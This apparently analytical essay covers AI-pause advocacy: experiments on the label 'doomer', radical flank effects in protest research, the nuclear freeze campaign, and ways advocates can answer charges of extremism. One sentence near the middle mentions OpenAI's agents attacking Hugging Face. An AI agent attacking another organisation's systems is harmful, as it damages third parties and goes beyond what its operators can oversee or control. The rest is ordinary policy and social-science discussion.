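Researchers need about 1,570 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups at the usual significance level. Six groups would take about 9,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their experiments on AI headlines. Testing whether "doomer" hurts a scientist's credibility more when she asks for a pause than when she only gives a warning would take twice as many people per group, because it compares two differences, each with its own error.

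The critic's identity could matter as much as the label. If Trump called a scientist a doomer, Republicans might trust her less and Democrats might trust her more, so average trust could stay the same. Researchers should therefore test different critics and decide in advance to report the results by party.

Separate versions for AI researchers and legislators' staff would have to be smaller, because few of them would agree to take part. With only the two groups that read the objection, about 350 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

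The main weakness of this design is that participants would read the word "doomer" only once. The public has been hearing it since 2023, and anyone it has already influenced would begin the experiment with less trust in the scientist, whichever version they read. A small difference between the versions would show that one more use of the word does little harm, but it wouldn't rule out harm from years of earlier use.

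## Whether radical demands help or harm moderate advocates

Many people who want AI regulated want safety tests, audits or compulsory reports of serious incidents rather than a pause. Some of them fear that campaigners who talk about stopping AI will make these measures harder to win. Those campaigners often expect their demands to help, because a senator who has just read a bill to ban superintelligence will find an audit requirement reassuring. Sociologists call either outcome a radical flank effect, meaning that a movement's radicals raise or lower support for its moderates.

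### Contrast and association

Radical activists can help moderate advocates by contrast. A voter who compares Alex Bores's New York bill on safety plans and incident reports with Stop AI's proposal to destroy every leading model will probably find the bill mild. But radicals can also harm moderates by association, since a voter who watches police arrest people outside OpenAI may decide that everyone who worries about AI is unreasonable, including Bores.

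Contrast with radicals helps moderates only among people who see two separate groups, so the result depends largely on how clearly the audience can tell the factions apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderates gain 4 points of support among people who see two groups and lose 10 points among people who see one. Their overall support then rises only if more than 10/14 of the audience, about 71%, sees two groups.

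Opponents can lower that share by calling everyone from Bores to Stop AI a "doomer". Moderates can try to raise it by stressing the differences, as Amodei did when he warned against "doomerism" and insisted that pacing was not pausing. His effort only partly worked. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) summed up the reaction to the slowdown call as "Let's hit pause. Or rather, let's hit 'pace.'" Fight for the Future had also confused pacing with pausing.

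### Experiments on radical tactics and demands

It is hard to tell from history alone whether radical demands help moderates more than they harm them. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effects" in 1984, found that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as other Black organisations grew more radical. But a group may also turn radical to get attention when moderates are already winning, in which case the moderates' success came first.

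*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, 1,116 participants read about an animal rights group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. Its activists either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood on meat trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty.

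The second experiment, with 1,656 people, did the same for climate groups. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either marched, or damaged companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Radical tactics by one group raised average support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants thought the moderates were less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

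Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment, but they greatly reduced support for the group that made them. In the animal rights experiment, a radical demand cut that group's support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to their mission statements.

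The researchers acknowledge that their design made the groups easier to contrast, because participants read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other. In ordinary life, a person may hear about a firebombing in April and an audit bill in September, and remember only that both involved AI.

Two of the same researchers had already found that extreme protest reduces support for a movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. Participants supported a movement less when its activists blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought such actions were immoral, felt less connected to the activists and identified with them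 less. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the movement's main position.

The two sets of results are compatible because Feinberg and colleagues mostly measured support for the activists who behaved badly, while Simpson and colleagues measured support for others in the same movement. An activist who blocks a road may lose supporters, a few of whom may move to a more moderate group.

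A larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, 8,001 French people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the drop was bigger for more extreme actions. A more moderate climate group did not benefit. If the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found almost every time. Either the effect depends on how researchers present the two groups, or it varies between countries.

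Smaller studies are inconclusive. *The Radical Flank* describes two experiments with 940 people in total. A violent flank raised support for moderates in the British experiment, but only lowered support for the radicals in the American one. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests alienated people from the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. Joly, Wagner and Carstens's *Worth the Risk?* (2025) likewise found that people disliked obstruction but did not significantly change their minds about the activists' goals.

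### Evidence from real protests

In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas licences, spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in a scientific journal in 2024.

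The COP27 climate summit took place during the same fortnight and could have raised support for every environmental group. The researchers think it did raise support for climate policies, but argue that it doesn't explain why support for Friends of the Earth, but not for climate policies, rose with awareness of Just Stop Oil. Still, the people who noticed the blockade may also have been the ones who followed the summit. The survey also asked about the two organisations one after the other, which may have made the contrast between them seem stronger, as in the experiments.

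Radical protests can improve opinions of moderate activists in one audience and worsen them in another, which an average across both can hide. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected opinions of Fridays for Future, which held authorised marches. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate 225,121 comments on German news sites. For every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% in left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% in right-leaning ones. The benefit did not last, and over the longer term, coverage of Last Generation did less for Fridays for Future among left-leaning commenters than coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

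People who comment on news articles are unusually political, so the public as a whole is probably less divided than they are. Simpson and colleagues found no difference between Republicans and Democrats. But a gain among Democrats may not carry over to Republicans, which matters to an AI advocate who needs Republican votes.

Just Stop Oil also shows how opponents try to link moderates to radicals. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found the word "eco-zealots" in 1,353 British press articles that mentioned the group between March 2023 and March 2025. The *Daily Mail* used it in about a third of its articles on the group. The government and right-leaning newspapers also tried to tie Just Stop Oil to the Labour Party. Labour still won the 2024 election, for many reasons besides climate policy. Berglund and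 colleagues conclude that the group did not turn the public against cutting emissions to net zero, but had an ambiguous effect on support for the climate movement.

| Study | People | What made the flank radical | Effect on support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | Tactics | Up 0.24 on a 7-point scale |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | Tactics | Up 3.8 on a 100-point scale |
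| Simpson and colleagues, both experiments | 2,772 | Demands | No significant change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | Tactics | No gain |
| Social Change Lab | 1,415 | Tactics | Up 2.6 percentage points, partly during COP27 |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | 225,121 comments | Tactics | Up on the left and down on the right, briefly |

According to the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and judged harm more likely when the radicals used violence. In a study by Simpson and colleagues, moderates benefited even though the radicals threw stones, but participants had just read that the stone-throwers belonged to a different group. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, many people had to work out for themselves whether the attacker and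 moderate advocates belonged to different groups.

### The dispute over an AI safety movement

Until about 2023 most AI safety advocates worked quietly, as researchers inside companies or as advisers to governments. The case against changing this approach comes mainly from *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) by Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as clearly distinct. He doesn't expect this in AI, because few people know the field well enough to tell its factions apart, so they will judge all of it by whichever protest makes the news. Campaigners and policy organisations are also likely to share donors, and MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety, had begun to steer some participants into movement-building. An opponent could therefore cite funding and staffing ties to link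 a careful think tank to a protester.

Leicht also thinks that organised campaigning can devalue existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly because they believed opposition to the ban was spontaneous. If donors had visibly built that opposition, he argues, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Officials in the Trump administration were already tracking who funded AI safety groups.

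Leicht also argues that useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but a mass movement struggles to change its demands because members treat a change as a betrayal. A campaign for a pause at GPT-4's level would soon have been out of date. And since nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, members can't tell whether they are winning and may drift towards more tangible complaints about technology companies. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists worried about copyright.

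PauseAI's supporters answer that quiet advocacy has won little that lasts. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, insiders helped shape Joe Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, but Donald Trump cancelled the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, says climate campaigners learned long ago not to let industry set the narrative. He thinks a pause is already popular and that PauseAI's job is to turn that popularity into action. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which challenged a practice deeply embedded in the economy.

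Some supporters also think moderation has drawbacks. Garrison Lovely admits in *Help me launch Obsolete*, an appeal on behalf of his book, that he used to look for proposals that wouldn't get him "written off as naive", and says that in trying to be taken seriously he had stopped being serious. A more cautious post, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, argues that protests are unlikely to win a pause soon because few powerful politicians support one, but may raise awareness and shift the Overton window.

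Leicht is most convincing about officials. A White House adviser can look up who funds an organisation and may use what they find. Voters mostly won't look, so shared donors are less likely than similar names or a single label to make them associate one group with another. Leicht also describes the push for a movement as well-funded, which doesn't fit PauseAI's global organisation well, since it has struggled to raise money.

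Events since then support some of Leicht's predictions. PauseAI had already dropped GPT-4 from its headline demand. Freeze AI combines concerns about extinction with concerns about jobs and data centers, and its demand is vaguer than PauseAI's, as Leicht would expect. But the campaign's founders came from outside AI safety, so AI safety donors could not have prevented it by taking his advice. A broad movement now exists, and moderates have to decide how to deal with it.

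It is much harder to say whether that movement has hurt the experts. Neither Trump's "hoax" post nor the accord he signed two weeks later had much to do with a protest. OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face probably did more to change the debate than any protester did.

### A radical demand with lawful tactics

Most groups that want a pause pursue it by conventional means. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the EU to lead efforts towards a pause on the most powerful AI until countries have drafted a global treaty. Sanders introduced a bill. The main exception is Stop AI, whose members block doors.

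Simpson and colleagues tested whether a group with a radical demand but peaceful tactics affects support for a more moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the moderates was 5.12 when the other group's demand was radical and its tactics peaceful, and 4.90 when its demand and tactics were both moderate. In the climate experiment, the averages were 70.2 and 68.4. Both differences favour the moderates but could easily be due to chance. If the four groups of participants in the climate experiment were of equal size, the true effect there could be anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5.5.

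PauseAI's demand therefore probably has little effect on moderates' popularity. For example, it would probably not much change public support for Guardrails Action, which warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

The experiments also suggest that a group loses a lot of support when it makes a radical demand. This probably applies less to PauseAI than to Stop AI. Participants judged plans to end all use of animals, or to end fossil fuel use within a year, which few people want. Because a temporary pause is popular, many people would not consider it radical.

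None of these studies looked at bargaining. An AI company that fears a ban may stop fighting an audit law, and a legislator who won't vote for a pause may want something milder to show worried constituents. Radical demands could therefore help moderates even if the public liked the moderates no better.

### The nuclear freeze

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze also combined a sweeping demand with mostly lawful tactics. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. Lovely explains that Forsberg chose a simple demand that applied to both countries because most people avoided campaigns against single weapons, which involved technical arguments and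 one-sided concessions.

In 1980, 59% of voters in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze on nuclear weapons, although Ronald Reagan carried the same districts. In June 1982, an estimated 1 million people marched to Central Park in New York. Ten states voted on the freeze later that year, and only Arizona rejected it. These and local votes covered about a third of the American electorate. The supporters included retired admirals, labor unions, balanced-budget conservatives and the country's Catholic bishops, which made the movement difficult to dismiss as fringe.

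Congress was less enthusiastic about a nuclear freeze. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution it passed was not binding, and an amendment would have ended the freeze if weapons reductions did not follow. Three weeks later the House approved money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze that October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Many voters who liked the idea evidently cared more about other issues.

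Reagan also said in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's sincere supporters, and in November that foreign agents had helped to create the movement and keep it going. The House Intelligence Committee had already questioned the FBI and the CIA, and its chairman, Edward Boland, said in December that the hearings had produced no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. An FBI report made public in March 1983 concluded that Soviet agents had tried to influence the movement but did not control it.

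The charge was therefore only partly true. The Soviet government did want to exploit the campaign, just as China might welcome an American slowdown in AI, but it did not create the campaign. The House still passed the resolution six months later, though the majority might have been larger without the accusation.

People still dispute how much the nuclear freeze campaign achieved. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. But Reagan had entered office as a critic of arms control, and by April 1982 he was responding to the movement, according to The Nation (2023). In a radio address that month, he said that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Talks on reducing long-range weapons began in June. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, which went further than freezing their numbers.

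Lovely credits the movement with Reagan's change of course. The timing supports this much better for the speech and the talks than for the treaty, which came four years after the campaign's peak and two years after Gorbachev took power. Reagan also hated nuclear weapons for his own reasons, and his supporters say his military build-up made the Soviet Union negotiate. *Efficacy of AI Activism* attributes to activism 20–40% of the influence on Reagan's shift and 5–15% of the influence on the later treaties. These figures are guesses, but giving activism less credit for the treaties is reasonable.

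Moderates seem to have gained from the nuclear freeze campaign too. In 1983 Senators William Cohen and Sam Nunn proposed a "build-down", in which each country would scrap two old warheads for every new one it deployed. Reagan adopted the idea in October. A senator who thought a freeze was reckless, but whose constituents had voted for one, could support the build-down instead. Cohen and Nunn might have proposed it without the freeze campaign, but it is the sort of compromise that advocates of AI audits hope for.

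Noah Rothman (2026) attacked the comparison between freezing AI and the nuclear freeze in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review* on 1 December 2026. He calls the people who want to freeze AI the technology's "most dogmatic opponents". The article's summary repeats the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict that the nuclear freeze was "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

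The strategic case against the freeze was serious. The Soviet Union had already deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and NATO's new missiles were not due until late 1983. A freeze in 1982 would have preserved that gap and left Reagan without the missiles he traded away in 1987. Forsberg's supporters replied that the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other many times over, so a gap in one type of weapon hardly mattered.

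Lovely and Rothman can both be right, because Lovely mainly praises the freeze as a way to organise people, Rothman criticises it as a policy, and a bad policy can still be effective pressure. But Lovely's comparison has a weakness. Forsberg said exactly what would stop and which two governments would stop it, and American satellites could count Soviet missile silos. Freeze AI has specified neither a level of capability nor who besides the United States would have to comply, so it is more open to the charge of strategic emptiness than the original freeze was.

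### Carson, Ehrlich and the choice of cases

Advocates who are called alarmist often think of Rachel Carson. Her 1962 book *Silent Spring* warned that DDT and other pesticides were killing birds and building up in the food chain. Critics in the press and the chemical industry called her hysterical, but her demand was more moderate than they implied, since she did not want to ban all chemical pesticides. President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her in 1963, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Some of what she wrote about cancer has held up less well.

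Critics prefer the example of Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed far fewer people, and food production grew faster than the population. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

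Carson was right even though critics called her hysterical, while Ehrlich, a respected scientist, was badly wrong about a catastrophe. These two cases don't show how often people called alarmist turn out to be right. They are also a poor sample, because people remember Carson for being so right and Ehrlich for being so wrong. To estimate how often each outcome happens, a researcher would have to list everyone whom, say, the main American newspapers called alarmist between 1960 and 1980, and only then check who was right.

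Miller chose abolition as an example, and it succeeded, though it took 46 years from the founding of the main British campaign to the law that ended slavery in most of the empire. A fair list of movements would also include the many campaigns that achieved nothing and that few people now remember. Experiments can be cited just as selectively. Anyone who cites Simpson and colleagues to show that radicals help moderates should also mention the French experiment, which had nearly three times as many participants and found no such effect.

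## How advocates can respond, and what each response costs

An advocate who expects critics to call her an extremist should first decide whether to ask for everything she wants or for less, because that choice determines which criticisms of her are fair.

### Stating the full demand or asking for less

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks advocates should say plainly what they believe. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that speakers who seem ashamed of a belief teach listeners to find it shameful. He recalls a dinner where the boldest warning other guests would give an elected official was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

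Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. It would also have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. He had advised the bill's drafters to name the threat of extinction. They didn't, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Soares thinks politicians saw it as a dispute about regulating an ordinary industry, because people who believed everyone was about to die would ask for more than annual reports. He says listeners notice the mismatch and find it "fishy". A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

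He also points to early praise for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time of writing, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. This suggests that plain speaking may persuade politicians without making it safer for them to agree publicly.

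Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that designs safeguards against misbehaving AI, agreed in a comment on Soares's essay that advocates shouldn't sound ashamed. But he thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience finds it contentious, because listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. He also thought a stronger SB 1047 would have been less likely to pass. Later events support him. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but drops the audits and the shutdown requirement. Soares could answer that SB 53 doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. He recalls expecting that his version would hurt the bill's chances but improve the public debate, so he and Shlegeris partly disagree about what a bill is for.

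In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Shlegeris (2025) argues that asking for less helps him think clearly. He looks for safeguards that AI companies could adopt on a small safety budget. The company staff he talks to know the subject and judge him harshly if an argument is weak. He can add caveats without losing their attention, and he can see whether they do the specific thing he asked for. Campaigners mostly talk to people who know less and whose attention they first have to catch, so they can go a long time without anyone correcting them. For example, Stop AI's training limit appears to mix up units, an error that an informed audience would have caught within minutes.

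Yudkowsky objected that moderates tend to hold beliefs because the beliefs sound reasonable. He cited a 2021 forecast of human-level AI around 2050 and a report that put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, both of which he considers absurd in retrospect. Another commenter replied that a person can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs, which is fair, since Shlegeris was defending methods. But Shlegeris exaggerates the contrast. When PauseAI protested at Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, it accused the company of breaking a particular promise about safety testing, and that sort of campaign requires knowing the details.

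Smaller demands sometimes win outright. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. In the same article, a Republican pollster says that AI came last among voters' reasons for their choices, at 1%. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right if the first poll asked for a single main reason and the second asked people to rate each issue. But a county's refusal of a data center does little to slow frontier AI if the company can build in the next county.

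Asking for less becomes dishonest when the advocate hides the larger aim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of legislators' aides will listen to someone who openly wants a pause, 60% will listen to someone who seems to want only audits, and 10% will listen to someone they have caught hiding a wish for a pause. Hiding the aim wins more listeners on average only if the chance of getting caught is below 40%. The chance is probably higher than that for anyone who has argued for a pause on a public forum, and getting caught may also reduce trust in colleagues who hid nothing.

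An advocate can avoid this without leading with the pause. She can campaign for audits and, if an aide asks, say that she would also like a pause but that audits are worth having anyway. Soares similarly recommends telling a senator what you believe, accepting that he may disagree, and working with him where your interests overlap. Soares warns that people who talk only about terrorists and bioweapons this year will exasperate officials when they return next year to talk about extinction.

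Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, wants to take the full warning to the public. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, lists points on which she and her colleagues disagree. She thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation, since a badly written rule would usually slow AI down by accident. She sees little risk that a stop would last for an extremely long time, and compares worrying about that to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous.

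There is a reply to each of these points. A badly designed stop could make the outcome worse as well as delay it. One commenter on Soares's essay compared people who say only that AI should stop to the Iranian leftists who said only that the Shah's regime should stop, and who had little control over what came next. On restarting, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be hard to revive, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Biologists resumed most recombinant DNA work after seven months, but American utilities started hardly any new reactors for decades after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Grace is probably right that a stop wouldn't last forever, but may underestimate how long a restart would take, because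 frontier AI is closer in cost to a reactor than to recombinant DNA work. As for the public, the danger is that AI risk becomes a partisan issue.

### Rejecting the word "doomer" or adopting it

An advocate can reject the label, as Amodei did. This helps if listeners then distinguish her from the people the label fits. But it also implies that doomers exist and that respectable people avoid them, which hurts her allies. It may also fail, since Trump attacked Amodei anyway.

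Some movements have adopted the insult instead. The *Daily Mail* coined "suffragette" in 1906 to belittle militant campaigners for women's votes, who later used it as the name of their newspaper. In experiments published in 2013, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues found that observers saw people who applied a derogatory label to themselves as more powerful, and that the label came to seem less negative. But the labels were mostly slurs against groups such as women and gay people, and the effect may be different for a word that describes an opinion.

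Advocates can adopt "Luddite" more easily than "doomer". The journalist Brian Merchant has written a book defending the original Luddites, who had a real grievance and a record that a modern reader can admire. "Doomer" describes someone who expects the worst, but most people who want a pause think the worst is avoidable, and someone who puts the risk at 10% expects it not to happen. Adopting the word as a joke among friends does little harm, but using it on television would concede the charge of alarmism from the start.

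### Denying the charge

A bare denial can spread an accusation. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues showed people newspaper headlines that accused a political candidate of something, posed the accusation as a question, denied it ("Bob Talbert Not Linked With Mafia") or were neutral. The questions hurt readers' opinions of the candidates nearly as much as the accusations did. The denials did less harm, but readers still thought worse of those candidates than of the ones in neutral headlines.

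Later work explains part of this. Ruth Mayo, Yaacov Schul and Eugene Burnstein found in 2004 that people handle a negation better when the negated word has a ready opposite. They turn "not guilty" into "innocent", but when no opposite comes to mind they may remember the word and forget the "not". By that logic, "I'm not an extremist" should do less harm than "I'm not a doomer", because listeners can remember the first as "moderate". The political scientist Adam Berinsky found that merely repeating a rumour about Barack Obama's health care reform made it more powerful.

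Other research is more encouraging. In 2020, Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick ran three experiments with 1,718 people to test whether correcting a false claim would spread it to people who had never heard it. A week later, people who had read the correction were no more likely to believe the claim than people who had read nothing. These corrections explained what was wrong with factual claims, whereas Wegner's headlines gave readers no reason to reject a slur on someone's character.

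An advocate who answers a charge should give the facts that contradict it. "We want a six-month stop to training the largest models, and products already on sale can stay" is more informative than "we are not Luddites", and doesn't repeat the insult. But answering the charge takes time away from discussing AI and lets critics choose the subject. If few people have heard the charge, it may be better to ignore it.

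Denial is weakest against the charge of dishonesty, because a liar would deny it too. Coxon denied in advance that his resignation was a stunt, but Sacks questioned it anyway. Coxon also gave up shares, which was better evidence of his sincerity than anything he could have written.

### Warning audiences in advance

Advocates can also describe a misleading attack before their audience hears it. Psychologists call this inoculation, because a weakened dose of the argument is supposed to prepare people for the full version. In a 2017 experiment with 2,167 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Also showing them a petition against that view, supposedly signed by thousands of scientists, erased nearly all the gain. A general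 warning that some groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of it. A detailed warning, explaining that the signatories included fake names and that very few were climate scientists, preserved about two thirds.

Advocates can anticipate a particular misreading and state the fact that refutes it. The 2023 letter did something like this when it said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general. Many critics misread it anyway, but readers who checked the letter could see that they had.

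The protection that warnings give fades over time without reminders. Warnings can also make people suspicious of everything. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of games that teach players to recognise fake news, they found that players mostly became more likely to call any headline false, including true ones. An advocate who trains people to distrust claims about AI may lead them to distrust her own claims too.

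The technique also works against attacks that aren't misleading. If PauseAI told its members that anyone who called them alarmist was probably working for the industry, it would be protecting them from fair criticism and giving critics better grounds for calling the group a cult. A warning should name a specific false claim and the evidence against it, and leave out the critic's motives unless they bear on the claim.

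### Giving probabilities and admitting uncertainty

An advocate who says "I think there's a 10% chance of catastrophe" is harder to call an alarmist than one who says everyone is about to die, and she loses much less trust after a year without a catastrophe. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty can make her sound weak, depending on how she does it.

An advocate who says "I'm confident that the risk is at least 5%" is likely to be received better than one who says "I don't really know, but it might be bad". In five experiments with 5,780 participants, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested ways of expressing uncertainty about figures such as the unemployment rate. Giving a numerical range lowered trust in the figure only slightly and hardly affected trust in its source, while saying in words that the figure was uncertain did more harm. In 11 studies with 4,806 people,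 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) found that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range.

Admitting some uncertainty can increase trust, but admitting too much can undo that gain. In a 2019 study by Lauren Howe and colleagues, Americans trusted climate scientists' prediction of sea level rise more when it came with a best and a worst case. The gain disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges could make the damage worse by an amount nobody could predict.

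Unemployment figures and sea level forecasts come from measurement and models, whereas Hinton calls his own 10–20% estimate "a wild guess". A critic can fairly ask what such a number adds, though listeners at least learn from it how the speaker would bet. Another difficulty, raised in the comments on Soares's essay, is that many people have learned to ignore anyone who says that a tiny chance of a huge disaster should override everything else. Soares thinks that advocates who believe the risk is substantial do damage when they retreat to "even if the chance is very small". A sincere estimate of 10% doesn't have this problem, because people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

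### Specifying triggers, end conditions and enforcement

Much of the argument that a pause is extreme depends on its terms being unspecified. Advocates can respond by stating what event would start the pause, what would end it, and who would check. A dispute in late 2026 shows how much difference this can make.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post against a strategy he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause but objects to people who campaign mainly or only for individual companies to stop. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

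The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied in more detail in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complaining that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs and defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It moves its staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. It then works with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition, and it resumes training if the others don't follow.

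That last condition addresses the objection that a company pausing alone will just lose to its rivals, because it would lose some time but stay in the race. But Irving points out that a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier to win support for than an ordinary one. The company has to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A rival that says it has slowed down may be lying, or may have hit a technical problem.

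Precise terms also go out of date, as PauseAI found with its limit at GPT-4's level, and they divide supporters. Nurses, students and union organisers can all march behind "Freeze AI", but some would leave if they were told that the freeze covered only the largest training runs and not hospital chatbots.

### Recruiting unlikely allies and disclosing money

People find a message more believable when it comes from someone they would expect to oppose it. In Berinsky's study of rumours about health care reform, a rebuttal worked best when it came from a Republican, who had no political reason to defend a Democratic law. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence had this advantage. Steve Bannon's signature made it harder to dismiss as a left-wing project, and Hinton's made it harder to dismiss as ignorant.

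Conservatives have since organised in their own right. Humans First, a conservative-led group, published an "America First AI Policy" in October (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). In July, Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $20 million, announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

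Allies bring other opinions that an advocate may not share. Visa restrictions may please Humans First's supporters, but they would embarrass an advocate whose colleagues are immigrants, and an "America First" platform fits awkwardly with a treaty that China has to sign. Some allies reject the central claim about extinction. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, says flatly that AI will not exterminate the human race, but thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. Someone worried about extinction can work with Merchant on a moratorium, but letting audiences think they agree would raise the honesty problem again.

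Opponents may also deny that the allies are real. Curtis (2026) made that accusation in July in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. In September, Crozier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The headline puts "independent" in quotation marks because the accusation is as much about hiding the funding as about receiving it. If a group names its funders on its own website, reporters have much less to expose.

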